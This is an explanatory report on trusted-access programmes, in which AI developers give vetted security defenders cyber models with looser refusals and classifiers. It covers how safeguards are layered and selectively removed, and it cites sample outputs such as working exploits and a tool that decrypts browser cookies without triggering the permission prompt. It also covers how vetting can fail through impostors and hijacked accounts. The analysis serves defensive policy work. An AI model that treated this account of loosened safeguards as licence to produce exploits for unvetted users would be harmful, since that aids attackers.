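# Trusted-access programmes for dual-use AI: how developers choose and vet the people who receive less restricted models

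## What trusted-access programmes are and why they exist

In a trusted-access programme, an AI developer gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions than the public version. These programmes cover dual-use capabilities, which can be used for both defence and attack. They mainly concern cybersecurity, especially finding software flaws, and to a lesser extent biology. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began a pilot in February 2026. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, followed in April, and Google announced its own pilot in July.

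*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of its pilot, gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user might be a programmer who wants to repair a product, or a criminal who has copied the code from a target or downloaded it from a public repository and wants to find a way in. The correct answer is the same list of flaws in either case. Asking the user to explain helps little, since a criminal can easily lie. A developer that judges by the text alone must therefore serve both people or refuse both, and OpenAI conceded that restrictions meant to prevent harm had "historically created friction for good-faith work". Trusted access adds evidence from outside the conversation about who the user is, what work they do, and which systems they have permission to test.

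### From flaw to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. A case in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows what usually happens to one. The company's researchers used a security model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to examine V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. V8's compiler speeds programs up by leaving out checks it treats as unnecessary. In one place it wrongly skipped a check when converting values to whole numbers, so an undefined value became an unexpectedly large number. If a program then used that number as a position in a list, the compiler could treat it as inside the list and omit the usual test. An attacker could then read or overwrite memory that belonged to something else.

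An exploit is code or a method that takes advantage of a vulnerability. The first flaw in V8 was not enough for a full exploit, because the heap sandbox, an inner barrier, confines this kind of damage. GPT-5.6-Cyber found a second flaw that led out of the sandbox, and the two formed a chain. Both were zero-days, meaning the software's developers did not yet know about them.

OpenAI's researchers checked the findings and reported them privately to Google, which issued a patch, a code change that removes the flaw. Security workers call this coordinated disclosure, which means the finder tells the maintainer first and publishes only after there has been time for a fix. A criminal with the same model would have done the same technical work up to the point of reporting the flaw.

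Defenders need exploits to confirm that a suspected flaw is dangerous, because suspected flaws often turn out to be harmless. Running the exploit again after the repair shows whether the patch works. Some defenders work in red teaming, which means attacking one's own or a client's systems, with authorisation, to find weaknesses. The most common form is penetration testing, which Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) defines as simulating a cyberattack to learn how someone might exploit vulnerabilities. A penetration tester does much of what an intruder does, but with the owner's permission, which is written in a contract that is not normally available to the model.

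These ambiguities are old, but they became pressing for AI developers within a few months. Models' security skill is often measured with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), GPT-5 solved 27% of them in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% that November. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity under its own risk framework (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, 2026). Developers tightened their safeguards as the models improved, which also affected legitimate users. By August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading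 models.

### What a developer can change for a vetted user

Developers restrict public models in more than one way, and they can loosen each restriction separately. They train the model to refuse certain requests, such as help with stealing passwords, and this training applies wherever the model runs. They also use classifiers, separate automated systems that check requests and answers and block or flag those they classify as risky. A developer can switch off a classifier for one customer without changing the model. It can also train a permissive model, a version that refuses fewer security requests, and give only vetted users access to it.

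OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the layers handled two requests. The first was for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, so that the user could confirm a fix. With the public version of GPT-5.5, either a classifier flagged the chat or the model declined and offered a version scanner and detection rules instead. With trusted access, the same model built a deliberately vulnerable test server, an exploit that worked against it, and a page of documentation. The second request was to run the exploit against a live website, using a harmless command that reports the operating system. GPT-5.5 declined even for the vetted user, because its trained refusals were still in place. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the permissive model, wrote the attack workflow and tested it on a local test service. OpenAI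 chose these examples, so they illustrate the boundaries but do not measure how reliably the models kept to them.

The inner layer matters a good deal. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue tier, introduced in August, removes the system-level safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model at the time. On OpenAI's own set of advanced attack requests, the model completed 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, compared with 1.5% for the public version and 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. For that kind of work, a tier without a permissive model gives users almost no additional access.

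A model can be more permissive without being more capable, though the two are increasingly combined. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test. It trained GPT-5.6-Cyber both to refuse less and to be better at finding zero-days and chaining exploits. Developers can also use the same controls to make a model more restrictive. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, a later general model, so that it can apply stricter refusals to users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

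Anthropic relies more on the outer layers. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 only to vetted users, but both are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A separate product name therefore does not show that a model was trained separately.

Anthropic also lets customers benefit from a powerful model without prompting it themselves. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company argued that direct access poses the greatest danger because a malicious user can steer the model, and that the danger falls sharply when users receive only finished results. Its scanning product, Claude Security, therefore runs Mythos 5 in the background on a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Organisations that mostly want their code fixed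 may then not need trusted access, but the product is no use to penetration testers because customers cannot ask it for an exploit.

None of this makes a model "unrestricted", and the phrase "guardrail-free", which Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, put in a headline, misleads in the same way. Every major programme still prohibits some uses:

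- Anthropic bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a service until it fails), physical damage, extortion and election interference in every tier, along with any request that states a malicious purpose. Under the rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, approval loosens only the cyber safeguards, so the blocks on biology stay as they were.
- OpenAI told members of its pilot that they could not copy data out of other people's systems, create or deploy malware, or carry out destructive or unauthorised tests.
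- Google permits authorised attack simulation, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and malware analysis, for defence or academic research only, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

Prohibiting a use is weaker than blocking it, however. In one of the sample answers OpenAI published in August, GPT-5.6-Cyber supplies a tool that decrypts Chrome's stored cookies on a Mac without triggering the system's permission prompt. Red teams use such tools, and so do thieves trying to take over other people's accounts. At this level, the rule can restrict only what the user does with the code, so OpenAI has to enforce it through identity checks, monitoring and legal undertakings.

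### How the programmes developed

The main steps all fall within nine months of 2026.

- 5 February: OpenAI started the Trusted Access for Cyber pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, with an invitation-only route to more permissive models.
- 7 April: Anthropic launched *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to eleven named partners and more than 40 other organisations.
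- 14 April: OpenAI, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), extended its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams and offered the highest tiers a permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber.
- 7 May: OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure.
- 2 June: Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries.
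- 10 August: OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue for general defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced research and authorised attack.
- 6 October: Anthropic replaced the single access level of its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access.
- 5 November: OpenAI announced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which went first to a small number of approved customers, as Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported.

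The programme names overlap somewhat. OpenAI now uses the name Daybreak for its security models, code-scanning product and partner network as well as its access tiers. Anthropic ran Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program as separate schemes until October, when it began moving Glasswing members into the Specialized tier.

Google runs the closest counterpart. On 21 July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a limited pilot that would offer a security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners. The full programme, Fairwind, opened on 2 September with more than 650 partners, and gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and core technology platforms (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). Google also uses Fairwind to give defenders early access to general models. Vetted defenders received Gemini 4 Carbon in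 late October (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*). Google opened it to paying developers and businesses less than two weeks later (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*), which left defenders little time for large repairs.

Microsoft's approach looks more like an ordinary product. It released its first security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, in July. According to CBINEWS's *微软AI安全新方案* (2026), the company runs it inside MDASH, its tool for finding vulnerabilities, where the model handles up to 90% of queries and passes the rest to GPT-5.4. Microsoft announced grants for university laboratories and a network of outside red-teamers at the same event, but neither is a scheme for giving vetted users a less restricted model. Developers cannot operate such a scheme for models whose weights they publish,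 because anyone can download these files, run the model without the developer's classifiers and retrain it to refuse less.

### Invitation and open application

Anthropic and OpenAI began with different ideas about who should choose the defenders. Anthropic selected a few organisations by how much damage an attack on them would do. The company wrote that a successful attack on the code of any partner added in June could be catastrophic, and it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It said it kept the group small because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for general release of a model at that level of capability.

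A week after the Glasswing launch, OpenAI objected in principle to this kind of selection, writing that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It proposed instead to publish objective criteria, check identities by methods borrowed from banks' know-your-customer rules, and automate as much of the process as possible, so that lone researchers could qualify as well as large companies. Two days later, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI described the premise of its approach as broad access that grows "with trust, validation, and safeguards".

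OpenAI and Anthropic did differ, but the contrast is easy to overstate because they were restricting different things. Most members of OpenAI's programme received looser safeguards on models that the public already had, while Anthropic was sharing a model that it considered too dangerous to release publicly. When OpenAI had a comparable model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, it also limited access at first to a small set of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Anthropic promised an application route in a footnote to the Glasswing announcement, and by June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

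By October, OpenAI and Anthropic had both adopted tiered access, with a broad tier for defensive work and narrower tiers, with stricter checks, for people whose jobs involve offensive work. Some of their original disagreement remains. OpenAI lets individuals apply for both Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic admits individuals only to Defense Access, and it reviews every application for its highest tier jointly with the US government.

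## The theoretical case for giving defenders access first

Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about who should choose the defenders, but both relied on the same argument for letting defenders in before everyone else. It has three premises:

1. Capable models will spread. Attackers will sooner or later get from somewhere else what one developer holds back.
2. Defenders who get a capable model early can find and fix flaws before attackers find them.
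3. Vetting separates defenders from attackers well enough that early access helps defenders much more.

The case for giving defenders access first works only if strong models eventually spread to attackers, but slowly enough for repairs to reach users in the meantime. Defenders would have little need of a head start if strong models never spread, since a developer could keep its model private, and they couldn't get one if the models spread immediately.

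### From structured access to differential access

Developers limited access to their models years before the present programmes. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) present *The Oracle's Gambit* as continuing a line of work that runs from OpenAI's staged release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019 to the framework that Toby Shevlane called structured access in 2022. Under structured access, as *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) describes it, the developer typically keeps the model on its own servers, accepts requests only from authenticated users, and can cut off anyone who misuses it. Proposals for know-your-customer checks soon followed. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey of experts, listed them among the practices that AI laboratories might adopt. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compared them to the rules in biotechnology,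 where people who want hazardous materials must justify the request.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) turned the idea into a procedure. The developer first decides which uses justify access to a dual-use capability. Applicants then submit a statement of intended use, much as academics submit protocols for risky research. The developer checks who they are, using government identity documents, lists of known terrorists, press coverage and the applicant's past requests to the model. For riskier customers, banks also look for a company's hidden owners. After granting access, the developer monitors whether a user's requests match the stated purpose and looks for signs that banks treat as suspicious, such as a sudden jump in activity or a change in the account's owner.

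In the same paper, Google DeepMind described two ways to build the barrier. A developer could keep two models, one without the dangerous capability, and let approved users reach the other through a separate, secured connection. Or everyone could use one model, with a permission check only for requests that involve a dual-use capability. The second design lets more people use the full model, and a user who gets around the model's refusal must still pass the check, but it depends on a system that reliably recognises dual-use requests. Google DeepMind presented both as early options and had not tested how well either would separate good users from bad ones.

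A longer proposal followed in June 2025 under the name differential access, which means shaping who can use AI with advanced security skills so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. It began with a complaint. Developers usually decided on access by asking how criminals might use a capability, and seldom asked which defenders could use it safely. The danger was an "offensive overhang", in which hostile states and criminals steal, download or build strong models while most defenders go without. The proposal described three approaches, to be chosen according to the model's risk:

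- Promote access, for lower-risk models: the developer releases the model openly or helps defenders to adopt it, for example with discounts and early trials.
- Manage access, for models of middling risk: the developer sorts users into tiers, with stricter identity checks and looser safeguards higher up.
- Deny by default, for the most dangerous models: only a few defenders get in, or the developer runs the model itself and supplies the results, such as a simulated attack by a hostile state.

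Under the proposal, the choice also depends on how securely a defender can handle a powerful tool and how much damage a successful attack on that defender would do. This leaves water utilities, schools and hospitals badly placed, because they are attractive targets but have few security staff. The suggested remedy is to give access to the software suppliers and security firms that protect many such organisations at once. Anthropic's initial choice of Glasswing partners follows the same logic.

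One of the proposal's four sample schemes, for authorising independent security researchers, closely resembles the programmes of 2026. Most people would use a model that blocks requests for working exploits. Researchers who passed an identity check could make such requests, but they would have to authenticate themselves each time they used the advanced features and accept closer logging. Tens of thousands of people might qualify. The scheme would need a classifier that could recognise dual-use requests and resist attempts to trick it, and a reliable way to identify and monitor researchers. The proposal also suggested that governments give liability protection to developers who followed agreed safeguards. It left open the important question of whether attackers who were denied access would respond by hacking the chosen defenders.

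### What a head start is worth

Landolt and colleagues modelled the argument as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer decides how long the defender has sole access to the new model. The defender and attacker then race over each flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, while the attacker only has to find it and write an exploit. Each side can attempt one step per round, which represents a week. A step that succeeds with probability *p* each week takes 1/*p* weeks on average, so the expected time for a side to finish is the sum of 1/*p* over its steps.

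For Claude Mythos Preview, the paper puts the weekly chance of success at 31% for finding a flaw, 26% for writing an exploit, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing it. Shipping the patch takes one week. The attacker therefore needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks on average, and the defender needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1, or about 10.2 weeks. The other entries in this table come from the same calculation, using the paper's lower figures for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier public model.

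| Who has which model | Defender ships a patch | Attacker has an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model speeds up both, but it doubles the attacker's lead, from 1.5 weeks to about 3. The patch comes first only when the attacker stays a generation behind. Even then, attacks remain possible after the patch is released, because users take time to install it (nine weeks for all of them, in this theoretical model) and an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. In the full game, the best policy for Mythos Preview was to give defenders 24 weeks of exclusive access. Attacks were then about a fifth less frequent than after an immediate public release.

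The direction of this result is more believable than the number of days. Five simulated experts, all played by GPT-5.1, estimated the weekly probabilities from benchmark scores. The developer's cost of delay is assumed, and the best window falls from 24 weeks to 12 if the two sides race over one flaw instead of two. The game also has a single defender, who always has access, and an attacker who never gets the new model before the window closes. This amounts to assuming perfect vetting and no rival developers.

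### How long the window stays open

A developer does not control how long defenders' head start lasts. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, ends it by matching the restricted model. This has already happened once, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on AI and software flaws with co-authors at the US standards agency NIST. GLM 5.3 came out in August 2026, four months after the Glasswing launch. In Anthropic's own comparison, it built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. The 168-day head start that Landolt and colleagues recommended would have run until 22 September.

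Other measurements give a longer gap. Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models matched closed models' scores on twelve security benchmarks about eight months later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the delay at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months in its evaluations of the previous year. The delay was longer on real software, where open-weight systems were first documented finding flaws without human help, as accurately as an expert, almost 14 months after the first system of any kind did so. That figure is an upper limit because people may have used open-weight systems this way earlier without publishing it.

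Whether four to eight months is enough depends on how fast a defender can work. In a sample of disclosures that Lbath and colleagues examined, vendors took a median of 96 to 119 days from receiving a report to releasing a fix. Landolt and colleagues use an industry average of 63 days for installation. Together these come to between five and six months, though the total is rough because it adds a median to a mean. A typical vendor that learned of a flaw on the first day would still be exposed at the end of a four-month window, but would probably have the fix released and installed within eight months. A browser maker that fixes flaws within weeks and updates its users automatically can do a great deal in four months.

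Open-weight models therefore limit the argument but don't defeat it, because a flaw that a vendor repairs during the defenders' head start stays repaired after attackers catch up. Lbath and colleagues conclude that restriction delays the spread of these abilities only by months and that defenders should plan as if attackers already had them, but they also advise anyone with early access to check their most exposed code first. If developers keep releasing stronger models to defenders first, each model gives defenders a new head start.

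Those repairs will have more lasting value if serious flaws are scarce, because a few months of searching could then leave attackers with little to find. If serious flaws are plentiful, attackers will find others. There is no sign yet in the public record that they are running out. In software whose age Lbath and colleagues could establish, people reported severe flaws at least a decade old 6 to 11 times as often in the summer and autumn of 2026 as in 2025.

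### Finding flaws and fixing them

The second premise depends on defenders and attackers looking for the same flaws. Before AI, the overlap seems to have been small. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscovered only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year. At that rate, attackers would not soon have found most of the flaws that defenders remove, and defenders would miss most of the flaws that attackers hold. AI may be increasing the overlap, because people who run similar models on the same code are likely to find similar flaws. This autumn three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any flaw found with a language model as public. A larger overlap makes a head start more valuable, but it also makes each delay in fixing flaws more dangerous.

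Defenders also have to be able to fix what they find. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that this is where the real shortage lies. "Bugonomics" is their word for the economics of producing, proving, prioritising and fixing security flaws. They divide the cost of a search into five parts:

*C*total = *C*G + *C*V + *C*I + *C*R + *C*T

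*C*G is the cost of generating possible flaws, *C*V of checking that they are real, *C*I of establishing how dangerous they are, *C*R of preparing and testing a patch, and *C*T of the maintainer's work in reviewing and releasing it. AI has sharply reduced *C*G. The other steps still take expert time, so cheaper searches can move the backlog to later steps without reducing it.

Their example is a campaign in which Claude Opus 4.6 searched the code of the Firefox browser. Anthropic submitted 112 reports, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. If checking each report takes an expert between half an hour and two hours, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking all 112 would cost between $5,600 and $56,000, compared with an assumed $5,000 to $20,000 for running the model. Anthropic did not publish the real costs, so the calculation shows only that checking can easily cost as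 much as searching. It also leaves out the cost of writing patches.

On this view, whether attackers or defenders gain from better models depends largely on the capacity to fix flaws. A company can budget for the extra work, but many open-source projects depend on volunteers who do it in their spare time. A programme that admits thousands of skilled bug hunters could send those volunteers more reports without giving them more time to deal with them. Pesoli and colleagues propose that organisations that depend on open-source software pay for the checking and send maintainers finished patches, with the results judged by accepted fixes per hour of a maintainer's time. Figures that Lbath and colleagues collected also support this view. Maintainers fixed only 5 to 26% of the reports that outsiders sent them in bulk, a pattern that predates AI. This is a reason to admit the owners of code before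 other bug hunters, but a weaker argument against giving defenders a head start at all.

Pesoli and colleagues wrote in May 2026, when there was little evidence from Glasswing. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, has since compared large technology firms in the project with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's rules exclude. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms but took no longer to fix reported flaws, so their capacity to fix them kept up with the increase. The chance that attackers were already exploiting a flaw when its vendor disclosed it fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms and about 60% relative to large firms elsewhere. Mosk considers this consistent with defenders finding flaws before attackers did.

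That reading is plausible, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. If a firm discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number as before, the exploited share halves without anyone preventing an attack. The study gives good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, and weaker evidence that early access stopped them. Anthropic also chose the firms, which were among the best equipped in the world. Mosk could see when vendors released patches, but not when users installed them.

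Some outsiders benefited indirectly. Independent researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. But defenders without access still had to rely on weaker models, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that the advantage goes to those who can obtain, afford and operate the most capable systems.

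Early access has limited benefits for defenders, because many intruders do not need a new flaw. Pesoli and colleagues cite two incident reports for 2025. Verizon traced 20% of breaches to exploited vulnerabilities, and the security firm Mandiant put the share at 33% of the intrusions it could explain. Stolen passwords and deceptive emails accounted for much of the rest, and a head start in finding flaws does little against either.

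### How well vetting has to work

Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for access controls on models as weak, because no one has measured how the identity checks developers have introduced affect misuse. An example with invented numbers shows what such a measurement would have to cover.

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 50 of them are malicious. Vetting catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 10% of the honest ones. The developer admits 8,955 honest applicants and 5 malicious ones, and refuses 995 honest applicants and 45 malicious ones. Since 96% of the people refused are honest, a refusal on its own is poor evidence of bad intent.

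If criminals hijacked 0.5% of the admitted accounts within a year, they would control about 45 accounts, nine times the number of impostors. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Malicious applicants admitted | Honest applicants admitted | Honest applicants refused | Accounts hijacked in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8,955 | 995 | 45 |
| Vetting catches 99% of the malicious | 0.5 on average | 8,955 | 995 | 45 |
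| Vetting catches 50% of the malicious | 25 | 8,955 | 995 | 45 |
| 500 applicants are malicious | 50 | 8,550 | 950 | 43 |
| Vetting rejects 30% of the honest | 5 | 6,965 | 2,985 | 35 |
| Criminals hijack 0.05% of accounts | 5 | 8,955 | 995 | 4 |

With these numbers, near-perfect vetting removes four or five misusers, while a tenfold cut in hijacking removes about 40, so better login security would do more than better background checks. Background checks would do more if many more criminals applied, which could happen as a programme becomes well known. Hijackings and impostors are equally common when criminals take over about 0.06% of accounts a year. Above that rate, hijackings are more common, and tightening only the admission checks addresses the smaller problem.

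Changing one assumption at a time ignores some connections between them. For example, stricter vetting usually catches more impostors but also rejects more honest people. A criminal refused by one developer can apply again under another name, try a competitor or download an open-weight model, so a refusal does not always prevent the misuse. The example also treats each account as one person with fixed intentions, but a company's account may have hundreds of users, any of whom could turn against their employer after passing every check. However, monitoring may catch a misuser before they do any harm, and the prospect of an identity check may deter some criminals from applying.

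The most serious omission is the difference in how much harm misusers do. With 5 impostors and 45 hijacked accounts, the two groups do equal total harm if the average impostor does nine times as much as the average hijacker. That is quite possible, since an account thief may lose access within hours when the owner notices, whereas a hostile intelligence service with a convincing front company could work undisturbed for months. But a hijacked account at a major software supplier might be worse than either, especially if it exposed a list of flaws the supplier had not yet fixed. The harm from wrongly refusing applicants also varies, since one may be experimenting at home and another may be the only maintainer of a library that thousands of companies use.

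## The published rules on who is admitted

### Invitation under Project Glasswing

Anthropic itself picked the first users of Claude Mythos Preview. According to Reuters' *Anthropic touts AI cybersecurity project with Big Tech partners* (2026), the launch partners in Project Glasswing included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

Anthropic chose the roughly 150 organisations that joined in June by how much damage an attack on their code would do. It estimated that, for most of them, an attack would affect more than 100 million people. The new group brought in organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which were underrepresented in the first group. Many were vendors, meaning companies or nonprofits whose code many other organisations rely on. Every new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements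 before receiving the model.

This criterion measures how much depends on a defender, not how far the defender deserves trust. The difference hardly matters for the best-known firms. Anthropic knows who Apple is, and Apple would lose far more than it could gain by misusing the model. The criterion is harder to apply to smaller organisations. The June announcement gave no cut-off, no method behind the figure of 100 million and no list of the new members. A regional water company outside the group couldn't tell whether Anthropic had rejected it or never considered it.

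Organisations have been able to apply for Mythos themselves since October, when Anthropic merged Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program (Claims Journal, *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams*, 2026). Glasswing members go into the highest tier, Specialized Access, and do not need to seek approval again for current models.

Anthropic now reserves its top tier for teams that attack critical systems to test them, and it warns applicants that running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify them. A power company that Anthropic invited in June has a place in that tier, but a similar company that applied today to protect its own network would normally belong in the lowest one.

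### Anthropic's three tiers

The table gives the rules that Anthropic had in force at the start of December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, checking and ranking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, developing exploits and other attack tools | Authorised attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most dangerous techniques |
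| Users | No default limit for organisations; an individual's approval covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Documents | Proof of identity, company details, description of the work | The same, plus proofs that vary with the type of applicant | The same basic details, plus proof of authority to test such systems and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are running longer | None |

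All three tiers include Claude Mythos 5.2, so access to Anthropic's strongest public line of security models has widened a great deal since April. An independent researcher on an ordinary paid plan can now apply for a successor to the model that Anthropic first shared with about 50 organisations. The number of cyber safeguards that stay on depends on the tier.

An applicant signs in to Anthropic's Verification Portal and first chooses between business and individual verification. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, and nobody can edit or withdraw an application after sending it. For an organisation, an owner or administrator submits a single application. Approval covers only the account that applied, so a company with two Anthropic accounts must apply twice.

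The person applying needs a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, and may have to take a live selfie with a phone. All applicants describe their security work and how they will use Claude. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number, and attest to security controls, which are stricter in the higher tiers.

Defense Access has no further requirements. Anthropic's current instructions do not require applicants to have reported vulnerabilities before, although Claims Journal described the tier as open to researchers "with a record of reported vulnerabilities". Anthropic does advise applicants to link to evidence that it can check independently, such as a public registry or a bug bounty profile, and warns that a LinkedIn page or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Admission to this tier therefore depends mainly on identity and the applicant's own account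 of the work.

When an organisation applies, Anthropic checks the company and the person applying, and the company then chooses the users. On a Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user automatically, even though only the person who applied has proved their identity. On an Enterprise plan, an administrator assigns access by role, and Anthropic recommends giving it only to people who do security or related work. In the higher tiers, an administrator may add only members of the team named in the application, and every administrator of a developer account counts towards the limit of 75 or 25 people. If the total exceeds the limit, the whole organisation loses access until it is back within it.

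Applications seem to have come in faster than reviewers could handle them. In October Anthropic aimed to answer every applicant within seven business days. By December it had replaced that target with two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, and it acknowledged that it was missing the target for the longer reviews. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait. Customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider wait about five more business days for Mythos after approval.

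A refused applicant can try again after seven days, but better documents will not always help. In the October version of its rules, Anthropic listed several grounds for refusal that concern the applicant's situation: a main business outside defence, a legal environment in which a government could compel access, a risk that someone would divert the capability elsewhere, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies. An honest company with excellent testers could be refused on any of these grounds. Anthropic was more precise about what to submit than about whom it would refuse. It did not say which countries worried it or how much military work was too much.

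### The proofs for Red Team Access

Anthropic asks for the most evidence in the middle tier, because both ordinary companies and professional attackers can apply there and the work looks most like a real intrusion. The evidence it asks for depends on the applicant.

- An in-house red team submits proof of its employer's security programme, such as the cybersecurity section of an annual report, a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type II report, or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It names the team and its leader and gives its approximate size. It confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also shows the team's skill through professional certificates, published work or a redacted internal test report. Operators of critical infrastructure add their listing in a sector registry.
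- An established testing firm needs only one item, in its own name: a listing as a CVE Numbering Authority, full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, recent credit for a CVE, or accreditation under a testing scheme such as CREST, CHECK or FedRAMP 3PAO.
- A small firm that has none of these must supply four things. Its registration must be at least a year old, it must have public information about its testing services, and at least two of its testers must hold certificates in offensive security. It must also supply a redacted statement of work, a test report or a client reference from the past 12 months.
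- A government red team names itself and its leader, gives its size, confirms that someone approves each test in advance, and shows its skill in the same ways as an in-house team. It needs no certificate for a wider security programme.

CVE is the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and a CVE Numbering Authority is an organisation that may issue entries in it. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A SOC 2 Type II report gives an outside auditor's view of how well a company's controls worked over several months. Anthropic's examples of personal certificates, OSCP, GPEN and CREST Registered Tester, all involve an examination in attacking systems.

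Meeting all the requirements on a list does not guarantee approval. Honest applicants can use the lists to see what to collect, and outsiders can use them to judge how strong the vetting is.

### What each proof can establish

An admission decision involves four questions about an applicant: who they are, whether they can do the work, whether they have permission to test a particular system, and how they have behaved before. The table shows how far each document, if genuine, answers these questions.

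| Proof | Identity | Competence | Authority to test | Past conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo identity document and selfie | Yes | No | No | No |
| Company registration at least a year old | Of the company | No | No | Very little |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or SOC 2 report | Of the company | In protecting itself | No | Some |
| Certificate in offensive security | Of the tester | Yes | No | Very little |
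| Recent CVE credit | Partly | Yes, at least once | No | Some |
| Testing accreditation | Of the firm | Yes | No | Some |
| Redacted report, statement of work or client reference | Partly | Some | For a past job | Some |
| Confirmation that someone approves each test | No | No | A promise | No |
| Employer's background checks on staff | Of the staff | No | No | Some, in the employer's judgement |

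Identity is the easiest of the four to establish, followed by competence. Neither helps much against a skilled criminal who applies under a real name. Selecting for competence may even increase the risk, because a dishonest expert can do more harm with the model than a dishonest beginner. Proof of competence is still worth asking for. Certificates and accreditations take time and money, so an impostor can't easily produce them in bulk, and they show that the applicant has a professional reason to want exploits.

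The published rules are weakest on authority, because permission belongs to a job rather than a person. A tester may have a client's permission to attack one server this week but not the server next to it. No document submitted with an application can show that a test months later is lawful. Anthropic therefore requires in-house and government teams to confirm that someone approves each test beforehand. Its published requirements for testing firms include no such confirmation, although those firms work on other people's systems, where permission is most likely to be in doubt. Anthropic does limit the tier to authorised work, and it approves client services separately.

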